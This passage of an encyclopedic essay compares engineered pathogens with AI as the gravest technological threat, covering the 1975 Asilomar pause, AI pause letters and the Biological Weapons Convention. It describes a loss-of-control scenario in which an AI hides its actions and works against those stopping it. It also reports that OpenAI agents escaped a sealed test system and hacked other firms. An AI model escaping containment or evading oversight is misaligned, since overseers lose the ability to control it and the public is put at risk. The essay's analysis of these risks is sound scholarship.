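# Engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence as rival candidates for the gravest technological threat

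## What was feared, and how two dangers can be compared

An engineered pathogen is a disease-causing microbe that people have deliberately altered. Biologists learned to move genes between unrelated organisms in the early 1970s, and some of them began almost immediately to worry about where this might lead. Physicists and computer scientists later came to share the worry. The main fear, which has changed little in fifty years, is that biotechnology may give a small group, or one careless laboratory, the power to start an epidemic that kills millions.

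Artificial intelligence is the newer candidate for the gravest technological threat. The idea that machines might escape human control goes back to Alan Turing and other founders of computing, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) recount in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts. Recent gains in AI capabilities have revived it. Researchers now assess the two dangers together. For example, the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* from RAND, an American research organisation, covers AI and severe pandemics along with nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes.

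Comparing the dangers of engineered pathogens and AI takes some care, because people can mean several things when they call one "worse" and because part of the danger from AI is biological.

### The fear in its strongest form

A country that wants a nuclear weapon must enrich uranium or produce plutonium, and both require industrial plants that inspectors can watch. Christopher Chyba argued in his 2006 article *Biotechnology and the Challenge to Arms Control* that biological weapons have no bottleneck nearly as tight. They rely on the same science as medicine and farming, which every country wants, so nobody can keep that science in a few hands.

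Biotechnology is also getting cheaper and faster. Chyba reported that the speed of DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order, rose more than 500-fold between 1990 and 2000. It doubled about every 13 months, compared with every 18 months for computer chips under Moore's law. Nuclear experts often take comfort in the need for tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and can't get from written instructions. Chyba thought biology was coming to depend less on such skill, because automated equipment increasingly lets people carry out procedures they could not have worked out for themselves.

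Contagion also sets pathogens apart from nuclear weapons. While a bomb does its damage where it goes off, a contagious microbe multiplies in each person it infects, so the number of victims need not depend on the number of attackers.

If all of this holds, the first catastrophe caused by a handful of people could well be biological. Chyba and Greninger wrote in 2004 that the biotechnology revolution would "almost inevitably" put greater destructive power into the hands of smaller groups with the right technical skills. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022) forecast that, on current trends, tens of thousands of skilled people would within a decade have access to the information they needed to cause a new pandemic single-handedly. His forecast covers only access to information, and much of the dispute is about whether someone who has the information could act on it.

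Sceptics can point to the count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 cited in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). The only fatal one was the 2001 anthrax letter attack, which killed five people in the United States. Chyba, who took the threat seriously, warned against "apocalyptic dramatization" because it could damage the issue's credibility in the long run. When he wrote, ordinary infectious diseases were killing about 14 million people a year, mostly in poorer countries. He cautioned that if precautions held back the use of biotechnology against these diseases, much of the world might see real lives given up to head off hypothetical risks. He also conceded that turning a laboratory organism into a weapon is hard.

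Contagion can make a pathogen more destructive, but it can also deter people from using it as a weapon. The American biological weapons programme, which ended in 1969, chose not to build weapons from contagious agents because it could not control their spread, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological security. Most people with a cause also have a population they would rather not infect. The strong form of the argument therefore depends on attackers who are both competent and indifferent to who dies, and such people seem to be rare.

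The lack of a catastrophic attack so far may be less reassuring than it looks. If the chance of one were 1% a year, twenty years would still pass without an attack about 82% of the time. A quiet period of that length is evidence against the more alarming forecasts, but it is very weak evidence about the moderate ones.

Governments also cannot simply forbid the dangerous work, because so much of it is dual-use research, which is done for a good purpose but has results that could also be used to do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the example of Australian scientists who wanted a contraceptive virus to control pest mice and ended up with an exceptionally lethal strain of mousepox. The virus does not affect humans, but Bostrom was troubled that the work soon appeared in the open literature, where it might give others ideas. An information hazard is true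 information that could cause harm if it spread. The fiercest disputes have been over gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism a new or stronger property. In this debate, the term mostly refers to experiments that could make a virus more dangerous.

### Three biological routes and two AI routes

Chyba sorted biological risk into natural disease, illicit state programmes, nonstate groups, lone "hackers" and laboratory accidents. Natural disease falls outside a comparison of technologies, and lone hackers can be counted with nonstate groups. That leaves three ways an engineered pathogen could reach the public.

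States have the most money and scientists. By Millett and Snyder-Beattie's count, at least one government ran an offensive biological programme in most years of the twentieth century. Historians list 18 cases of use or possible use between 1915 and 2000, most of them before the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. Small groups have had far less capability, but a few have also had far less restraint. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe some that wanted to destroy most or all of humanity but lacked the means. A laboratory accident requires no malice, and the people involved already have the skill that a terrorist would lack, so sceptics' doubts about the ability of small groups do not apply to accidents.

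For AI, Bengio and colleagues separate malicious use, in which people use a technology as a weapon to do harm, from malfunction. The gravest malfunction they discuss is loss of control, in which an AI system causes harm by pursuing aims its makers did not intend, and they can no longer stop it. This requires a system with abilities that could defeat human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about whether all three conditions will ever hold at once. Some regard human extinction by this route as plausible, while others expect that systems will never acquire the abilities or that monitoring will catch the behaviour in time.

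| Route | Source of the harm | Does a person intend it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| State weapons | A government | Yes | Fear of retaliation and of infecting its own people |
| Small-group attack | A few people | Yes | Lack of skill and resources |
| Laboratory accident | Researchers at their normal work | No | Laboratory safety |
| AI misuse | Anyone from a lone user to a government | Yes | Safeguards on the system, and practical difficulties outside it |
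| Loss of control | The AI system | No | Limits of the system's abilities, and human oversight |

AI misuse clearly resembles the first two biological routes. Loss of control is closer to the laboratory accident, because something gets out that nobody meant to release. But unlike an escaped virus, the AI system in the severe scenarios hides what it is doing and works against the people who try to stop it, so a precaution that would contain a microbe might fail. However, severe loss of control remains a hypothesis, whereas everyone agrees that microbes can escape from laboratories.

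The routes also call for different remedies. Chyba pointed out that inspecting large production plants may deter a state but will do little about a small laboratory. He thought it was a mistake to reject a measure because it addresses only one or two kinds of risk.

### Catastrophe and extinction

A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, but there is no agreed figure for how large. Millett and Snyder-Beattie "loosely" set the line at 100 million deaths, a little over 1% of the people now alive. Other definitions give no number. In the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, Congress refers to events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". A definition that *For the Good of the Globe* quotes from the biosecurity literature depends on whether governments and the private sector could together bring the disaster under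 control.

The choice of test affects how real pandemics are classified. The influenza of 1918 killed more than 50 million people, and *For the Good of the Globe* puts excess deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021 at around fifteen million. Neither pandemic reaches Millett and Snyder-Beattie's threshold, but one could fairly argue that the 1918 pandemic, at least, would qualify under a test of control.

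Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future prospects. The second half of that definition comes from Bostrom, who wanted to distinguish permanent losses from disasters, however terrible, that people could eventually recover from. American law is narrower and counts only human extinction. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* notes that published estimates differ in the same way, since the philosopher Toby Ord's figures include a permanent loss of human potential, while an earlier survey asked only about extinction.

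The wider definition probably adds more to the risk from AI than to the risk from engineered pathogens. A pandemic that spares some people leaves survivors who may rebuild. An AI system that took control and left everyone alive but powerless would count as an existential disaster under Bostrom's definition but not under the American statute. Two researchers using different definitions could therefore agree on every scenario and its probability and still rank the two threats differently.

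Extinction is a very demanding standard for disease. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge the sceptics' reasons for doubt. The illness would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and spread faster than people could detect and treat it, and natural evolution often trades deadliness against spread. They answer that deliberate design might avoid that trade-off. They add that disease has nearly wiped out whole communities before, such as the Western Abenaki of north-eastern America, who lost 98% of their population after contact with Europeans. The Abenaki were a single people without immunity who faced several new diseases at once, so their losses show how bad a local collapse can be but leave open whether disease could kill everyone.

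### Three meanings of "gravest"

The "gravest" danger can mean the most likely, the deadliest or the soonest. RAND's assessment distinguishes these by giving each hazard's likelihood and consequences, where possible, and separately addressing whether the risk will change over the next decade.

An invented example shows how far the first two can diverge. Danger A has a 30% chance of killing 2 million people. Danger B has a 1% chance of killing 8 billion, which is nearly everyone alive. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths, the average toll if the same gamble could run many times over:

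- Danger A: 0.30 × 2 million = 0.6 million expected deaths
- Danger B: 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million expected deaths

A is thirty times as likely as B, but B's expected harm is about 133 times as great as A's. A health minister who must plan for what will probably happen may put A first, while an adviser who wants to save the most lives on average may put B first. They agree on the facts, and neither has made a mistake.

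They may also disagree about facts. The two dangers have equal expected deaths when the probability of B is 0.0075%, or about one in 13,000. Someone who thinks B is less likely than that should rank A higher on both counts. So the case for B can hold even if the estimate is far off, but only if the true probability is above some minimum, which is hard to show for an event that has never happened.

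The weight given to B also depends on whose lives count. Millett and Snyder-Beattie include future generations. They assume that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years at 10 billion people, so extinction would lose 16 million billion years of life. By this count, almost any chance of extinction outweighs almost any survivable disaster. Readers who doubt that we owe so much to people who may never exist will want more argument for including them, but the comparison of 80 million with 0.6 million does not depend on future generations.

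Something like the pattern in the example appears in real data. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use past studies of terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, which found that an attack that kills ten times as many people is only about three times rarer. Each tenfold increase in size therefore carries roughly three times the expected deaths, and the rare giant attacks account for most of the total. The extrapolation is the weak point, because the pattern comes from attacks that were mostly small and has to hold across many tenfold increases for which there are no cases. Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer their results as rough orders of magnitude.

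Timing can also reverse a ranking. Harvard's Belfer Center judges that the most immediate misuse of AI in biology is lowering barriers for inexperienced people, and that the misuse with the gravest consequences, AI-assisted design of pathogens, is a longer-term danger. Someone with money to address only one could sensibly start with the sooner danger even if it is smaller, or with the later one because its remedies take decades.

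Bostrom's early list explicitly ranked threats by their probability of causing extinction. It placed badly programmed superintelligence one place above a genetically engineered organism, and nuclear war and the misuse of nanotechnology above both. He meant the order as a basis for discussion. Later rankings have drawn on surveys of specialists and on superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions. It is disputed whether skill at questions that resolve within a year or two carries over to questions about the end of the century.

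### Where the two dangers overlap

Suppose a group uses an AI system to help start an epidemic. Bengio and colleagues would classify this as malicious use of AI, as would *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views that lists chemical and biological misuse among the dangerous capabilities of AI. A biosecurity specialist would call it a deliberate biological attack, and both labels are correct. The two dangers can also be linked without malice. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* (2025) says that advances in AI raise the risk of accidental as well as deliberate release.

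AI's share of the blame for such a disaster depends on what the group could have done without it. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other sources such as the internet. Large uplift would increase both the biological danger and the AI danger, while zero uplift would leave the biological danger unchanged and eliminate this part of the AI danger. Uplift is hard to measure directly because the law and the fear of creating information hazards keep researchers from testing people on the real task, so they mostly use harmless substitutes.

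Loss of control can overlap with biology too, since a system acting against human wishes might use a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues also expect AI to be useful for defence, in detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines. Anyone who lists biology and AI in separate rows of a table has to specify which row includes AI-assisted epidemics. If both do, adding the rows together counts the same deaths twice.

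## The pause on gene splicing and the Asilomar meeting, 1974 to 1975

The inventors of genetic engineering were the first to be alarmed by it. In 1974, eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to stop some of the most promising experiments in biology, and their colleagues complied. People who want to slow the development of AI often cite this pause, so it matters why it worked and whether it was necessary.

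Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources, often different species. In the early 1970s biologists found enzymes that cut DNA at particular places and leave ends that stick to other DNA cut in the same way. They could then attach a toad gene, for example, to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copied the toad gene whenever it divided. Researchers could now make as many copies of a gene as they wanted for study, and some hoped bacteria would one day make human hormones.

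Researchers spliced genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria there, including some that cause disease. If a laboratory strain with a dangerous new gene infected a researcher, the gene might spread, and nobody knew what the effects would be.

### From a telephone call to a worldwide pause

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. When she described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted colleagues, found that some shared the worry, and shelved the experiment within months.

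The evidence about SV40 was fairly reassuring. The virus had contaminated some early polio vaccine, and about 100 scientists who reviewed the matter in January 1973 found no sign of a change in cancer among the millions of people who had received it. But that June the biochemist Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had spliced two plasmids together. "Now we can combine any DNA," someone called out. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy's president turned to Berg.

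Berg gathered six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if the group "had any guts at all" it would tell people not to do the experiments. Their appeal, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* that July and soon became known as the Berg letter. Cohen and Boyer also signed it.

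The signatories asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked researchers to think hard before splicing in other animal DNA, but not to stop. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile science. According to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists had not tried to police themselves like this since 1939, when some physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

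Many biologists disliked the letter, but Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, report that everyone observed the pause. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the evidence for this is largely the scientists' own word. Still, biologists had little to gain by breaking the pause, because their main reward was credit for published discoveries, and publishing would have revealed the violation.

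### Three and a half days in California

About 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 90 were American and the rest came from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who spoke there, said in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that most participants were more excited about the research than worried about its dangers.

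The participants at Asilomar also quarrelled. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the Berg letter but now wanted to end the pause without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, made the members of that group admit they had too little experience with germs that cause epidemics.

Sydney Brenner, from Cambridge in England, proposed that biologists develop bacteria and viruses too feeble to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would probably do no harm. This became known as biological containment, to distinguish it from physical containment such as sealed cabinets and air locks. On the third evening the lawyers explained how an accident might lead to lawsuits, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might get the final say over the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the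 scientists more determined to reach an agreement of their own.

The next day they did, with only four or five votes against. The dissenters included Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the call for a pause, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had warned that the recommendations might become law.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the meeting had agreed most of the work should go ahead, and that "the effectiveness of the containment should match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk". They described four levels of containment. Minimal-risk experiments needed only ordinary hygiene, such as laboratory coats and a ban on eating. High-risk experiments required air locks, showers, treated waste and host organisms rigorously tested for their inability to spread. A few experiments, such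 as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, were too hazardous for any facility then available. The organisers called these assignments of experiments to levels provisional and thought many hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they feared.

The NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the meeting, and the NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. These bound only researchers funded by the NIH, but other federal agencies soon required them too, and most companies chose to comply (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress).

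### Weapons and the public

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of what he called "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare". The working group on plasmids, which included Richard Novick, a campaigner against biological weapons, had just urged an international ban on altering microbes for any military purpose, and wanted the conference to endorse it. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, recounts that the organisers left this call out of their draft. Baltimore explained that participants were split, and that some saw it as a matter of free inquiry. Berg offered a vaguer sentence about experiments that nobody should do with the containment "available today", and the meeting adopted it. The sentence didn't mention weapons, and it left open whether better containment might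 one day make such experiments acceptable.

The organisers apparently did not know how much the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered. An official from the American arms control agency told Baltimore only after Asilomar that it extended to new weapons. Matthew Meselson could have told them earlier. He had isolated the first enzyme of the kind that made gene splicing possible, and he had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons. He did not attend, and Cobb found no sign that Berg, who chose the guests, had considered inviting him. In 1982 the NIH committee declined to add a weapons ban to its guidelines because it thought the treaty was broad enough.

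Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, defended the narrow agenda by arguing that weapons, gene therapy and modified crops were still far in the future, while laboratories were about to do the experiments that had raised the alarm. This argument is reasonable for gene therapy and crops but much weaker for weapons, because the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to apply the new techniques to them. Better containment in American universities would not have affected that programme.

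Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, raised a different objection. Its open letter said that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, and the group wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter, and Brenner later said that most of them "just read and threw away" their copies. Nobody from the group attended. One member, Jonathan King, thought that going as the only left-winger among 150 people would have been a set-up.

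The organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in February 2025 tried to correct both omissions. They brought 300 people from six continents to Asilomar, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, and put biological weapons and AI on the agenda, as the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* records. Participants wrote a series of "entreaties" rather than a single statement, and each entreaty needed the support of only 10% of those attending, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. This allowed more views to be included, but an appeal with 10% support carries much less weight than a near-unanimous vote.

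Despite the new meeting's wider guest list, campaigners and academics argued in an open statement that scientists must not regulate themselves, and challenged the democratic legitimacy of whatever the meeting might propose (GMWatch, *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference*, 2025). Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, similarly argues that the main legacy of the 1975 meeting was a habit of scientific self-regulation, which he thinks protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but bred distrust later.

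### The accidents that never came

In the years after Asilomar, opponents fought the research in towns such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, and members of Congress introduced bills that ranged from licensing to a total moratorium. None of those bills reached a vote of either house. In March 1977 a television interviewer asked Berg whether he regretted speaking out. He answered that it had been right "in that time and place", but that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it again. The exchange appears in Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine.

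Meanwhile the biologists' own fears were fading. By 1978 the NIH had concluded that its rules were unnecessarily strict, and it loosened them that December and further in 1980. In July 1981 it exempted work with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of gene-splicing studies. Two scientists, one of them Baltimore, proposed replacing the rules with a voluntary code, but the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. By 1995 most of the experiments were unregulated, and some were taught in good high schools.

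No epidemic followed, and Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of gene-splicing experiments without a documented hazard to public health. The precautions may have worked, or the experiments may never have been very dangerous.

The order of events favours the second view, at least for ordinary gene splicing. If strict containment had been holding back a real danger, accidents should have started to appear after 1981, when most of the work became exempt from the rules, but they did not. Berg and Singer, who both helped organise Asilomar, concede that the people who saw no risk turned out to be right.

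The number of experiments also puts a rough upper limit on the average risk. Suppose there were 100 million of them, each with the same chance of causing a noticeable accident. If that chance had been higher than about 3 in 100 million, the probability of seeing no such accidents would have been less than 5%.

But an average is a poor guide to the most dangerous experiments. K-12 had lived in laboratories since the 1920s, and its safe record comes mostly from work that the 1975 meeting had not placed in its highest category. The history of cloning toad genes in this tame bacterium is therefore weak evidence that experiments meant to make a dangerous virus more dangerous are safe.

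Berg could not have known in 1974 how the pause would turn out, and Fredrickson insists that a fair judge of the decision should ignore both the absence of disasters and the later benefits. Given what was known then, halting a few kinds of experiment for seven months looks like a modest precaution against an unknown risk. The stricter rules that followed are harder to defend, since they stayed largely in force until the end of 1978. Some reassuring evidence was already available at the Asilomar meeting, where Anderson and a colleague reported that K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria, but Fredrickson says the debate moved too quickly for people to absorb such findings. Scientists had also agreed to avoid some of the experiments that could have settled the question of risk.

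The precautions may have worked in another sense, by making the research politically acceptable. Berg thought the scientists won the public's trust because they raised the alarm themselves, but the uproar that followed makes this only partly convincing. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) offers better support, finding that local regulation of gene splicing in the Boston area helped the biotechnology industry to operate there. The area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

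Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, judge the fears of 1975 "greatly overstated" but still call the guidelines a remarkable success, chiefly because scientists could change them as they learned more. That seems right. The system's best feature was that the scientists who designed it admitted from the start that they might be wrong and planned to revise it.

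### Three appeals about AI

In January 2017 AI researchers met at the same conference centre and drew up the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* describes the choice of venue as deliberate. The principles were weaker than the 1975 agreement. They urged developers to cooperate and not to cut corners on safety, for example, but they named no experiment to stop, and no funder made them a condition of a grant.

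The March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* was much closer to the Berg letter. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The biologists had stopped for almost exactly as long. But the leading companies did not agree. Most of the signatories were asking other people to stop, whereas Berg and his colleagues had promised to hold off themselves.

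The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all of them at companies building the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was one of them. By 2 August the number had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

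These signatories have the kind of credibility that Berg valued, because they are raising doubts about their own work. However, they asked for less than he did. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they want the American government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The biologists stopped first and worked out the rules during the pause, whereas the AI employees want to know in advance how everyone could stop.

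### Why the biologists could stop

The biologists' circumstances help explain the difference. Gene splicing was new in 1974, and so few laboratories had mastered it that many of the key people could later fit into a chapel at Asilomar. Frontier AI is also in few hands, and in one respect it might even be easier to pause, since training a leading model takes large data centres, which are harder to hide than a laboratory bench. But a company can also release a model for anyone to download and modify, and no agreement among developers would recall those copies. Rivalry between countries also makes a pause harder. Willison notes that Amodei, days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, was warning that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States.

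Public funding made the biologists' rules enforceable. A researcher who ignored the NIH could lose a grant, and the American government later used its control of funding again to pause some research on viruses. AI companies get their money mainly from investment and sales, so a government that wanted to restrain them would probably need new laws or some other form of leverage, such as control of chips.

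The biologists also gave up little. They put off a few kinds of experiment for seven months and could carry on with everything else. A pause on training more powerful AI models would stop the main thing the leading companies compete to do.

The commercial stakes differ even more, although money mattered more to the biologists than the usual account suggests. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, points out that Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and that Berg knew of the effort. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. In the race to clone the insulin gene that followed, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new safety rules. So the restraint held while scientists were competing mainly for scientific credit, and it began to weaken within a few years of large sums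 of money becoming available. In 2004, Berg doubted that the Asilomar model could settle disputes full of economic self-interest. He was thinking of stem cells and genetically modified crops, but far more money is at stake in AI.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as facing a situation in which all would do better if all held back, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do. If this is accurate, good intentions will not be enough, and companies will want proof that their rivals have stopped too. Anthropic had already called in June 2026 for a globally coordinated way to pause.

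The biologists also had the advantage of a safeguard they believed in. By the end of the Asilomar meeting, most of them accepted that weakened bacteria and secure laboratories would make the work safe enough to resume. AI developers have less reason for such confidence. According to Axios, OpenAI revealed a week before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared that its AI agents had broken out of a sealed test system, got onto the internet and hacked at least two other firms. Developers who paused AI would need containment that works even when a system tries to escape, or some other reason to think it was safe to start again.

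## The Soviet weapons programme and Aum Shinrikyo

The organisers of the Asilomar conference kept biological weapons off the agenda, but Joshua Lederberg and Matthew Meselson had worried about them for years. Lederberg had won a Nobel Prize for discovering that bacteria exchange genes, and Meselson had helped to prove how DNA copies itself. Both came to believe that strong countries had the most to lose from biological weapons and were foolish to develop them.

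### A weapon for the weak

In *Biological Warfare and the Extinction of Man*, a statement to a committee of Congress, Lederberg (1969) compared germ weapons with the atomic bomb. The great powers had kept nuclear weapons to themselves long enough to build a system of deterrence. "Germ power will work just the other way," he said. A small state or a band of insurgents could acquire great destructive power cheaply if it accepted an enormous risk. Lederberg likened further American work on such weapons to arranging for supermarkets to stock hydrogen bombs.

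He expected both secrets and microbes to leak from laboratories. He knew of no security system that could keep important information secret for more than five to ten years, so a hostile government could plant spies in American laboratories or simply wait. Microbes had escaped from careful laboratories before, and he thought nobody could rule out that a weapons programme would one day accidentally start a worldwide epidemic. The United States gained nothing in return for these dangers, because its nuclear missiles already deterred a biological attack and it did not need biological weapons to retaliate.

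Lederberg overstated one piece of evidence. He told Congress that the Black Death was a direct result of germ warfare, because Tartar besiegers had attacked a Genoese fortress in the Crimea with plague corpses and the Genoese then carried the disease to Italy. The next summer, at the 1970 Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, he conceded that plague would almost surely have reached western Europe anyway.

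Meselson had come to much the same view of germ weapons in the summer of 1963, when he was a consultant to the government's arms control agency and toured Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons centre in Maryland. His guide told him that the staff made anthrax in a seven-storey building with false windows, and that they did so because anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, Meselson recalls realising that the last thing the United States needed was a "super cheap strategic weapon". The country's interest lay in keeping such weapons too expensive for anyone else to afford.

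This argument appealed to self-interest, so it could persuade people who had no moral objection. Meselson wrote papers for his Harvard neighbour Henry Kissinger, who became President Nixon's national security adviser. Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and toxins, the poisons that living things make, three months later.

Meselson described other motives in the Future of Life Institute's *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019). He hated to see his own science perverted, and he feared a hidden kind of war in which countries would damage each other's crops or people and nobody could tell when it had begun or ended.

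Meselson said, though, that he had an easy target, because the Air Force could not calculate what the weapons would do, the Army feared infecting its own soldiers, and the Navy wanted to keep its ships clean. When the physicist Max Tegmark asked what lessons this held for a ban on autonomous weapons, Meselson replied that a treaty on war between robots might be much harder to get, although he had not thought about it.

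By 2000 biotechnology was a large industry. In *The Problem of Biological Weapons*, the printed version of a talk he gave that August, Meselson (2001) observed that people had turned every major technology to war, from metallurgy and explosives to aviation, electronics and nuclear energy, and asked whether biotechnology must go the same way. If it did, the power to kill on a huge scale might pass into very many hands, and people might also learn to manipulate how their enemies think, develop and reproduce.

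His answer was fairly hopeful. The means of making devastating biological weapons had existed for decades, yet the only use he counted was Japan's in Manchuria more than half a century earlier. Other historians list more possible cases. He wrote that people have often venerated weapons that cut or blast but have generally shunned disease and poison. He thought the outcome would depend more on the policies of the major powers than on cults and lone misanthropes.

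The pattern Meselson described makes some hostile use of biotechnology likely, but it is a poor guide to how often this will happen or how many people will die. The record of restraint is also hard to interpret. It may last if revulsion explains it, but if generals have held back mainly because germs are unreliable, it could end as soon as someone makes them reliable. Lederberg feared this, and urged the diplomats in Geneva to act while the weapons' military value was still low, before any great power came to depend on them. He also expected scientists to build a small virus from chemicals within ten years, but it took them about thirty.

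### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons, separate from any deal on chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Biological Weapons Convention, the first worldwide treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, or any equipment for using them in war.

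The convention therefore bans a purpose rather than a list of microbes. This keeps it from going out of date when biologists create something new, but makes cheating hard to prove, since a vaccine plant and a weapons plant may hold the same microbe and much the same equipment. Meselson noted that the convention also had no inspections, organisation or budget, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention had led to nearly 700 inspections in its first three years.

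Governments spent about six years negotiating a protocol to check compliance with the convention. The Bush administration pulled out in July 2001 and declared the convention "inherently unverifiable", as Chyba and Greninger recount. Meselson puts much of the blame on the trade association for American drug companies, which assumed that factory visits would hurt its members. The head of Merck, one of the largest, later told him that the firm would have welcomed them.

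Meselson still thinks an unverified treaty is worth having, for a reason he learned from a former Soviet negotiator. If a committee is about to approve a secret weapons programme, a foreign ministry official can object that it would violate the treaty and ask what will happen if other countries find out. Heads of state need to believe one another, so being exposed as a liar could wreck negotiations on unrelated matters. The treaty did not stop the Soviet programme, but it may well have stopped others, which would have left little evidence.

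Efforts to strengthen the convention continue. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by 18 August member states had formally agreed 90.6% of the text of a report on new measures. The remaining disputes included American questions about the phrase "legally binding" in the passages on verification. The group needs consensus to adopt anything, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. The last session is due to open on 7 December, ahead of a review conference in 2027.

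CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit for keeping biological weapons rarer than many people had feared. The convention probably helped, but it is hard to know how much, because most armed forces already had little interest in the weapons.

### The programme behind the treaty

The Soviet government made the opposite choice to Nixon's at almost the same time. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to 1969–1971 and the start of the new programme to about 1972. Soviet scientists had worked on natural microbes as weapons since the late 1920s, and now set out to genetically engineer strains better suited to war.

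Part of the motive for the Soviet programme was scientific. Zilinskas explains that Soviet biology had fallen behind and that biologists "played the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country. Another motive was suspicion of the United States. Meselson cites officials of the former programme who said their side believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a hoax.

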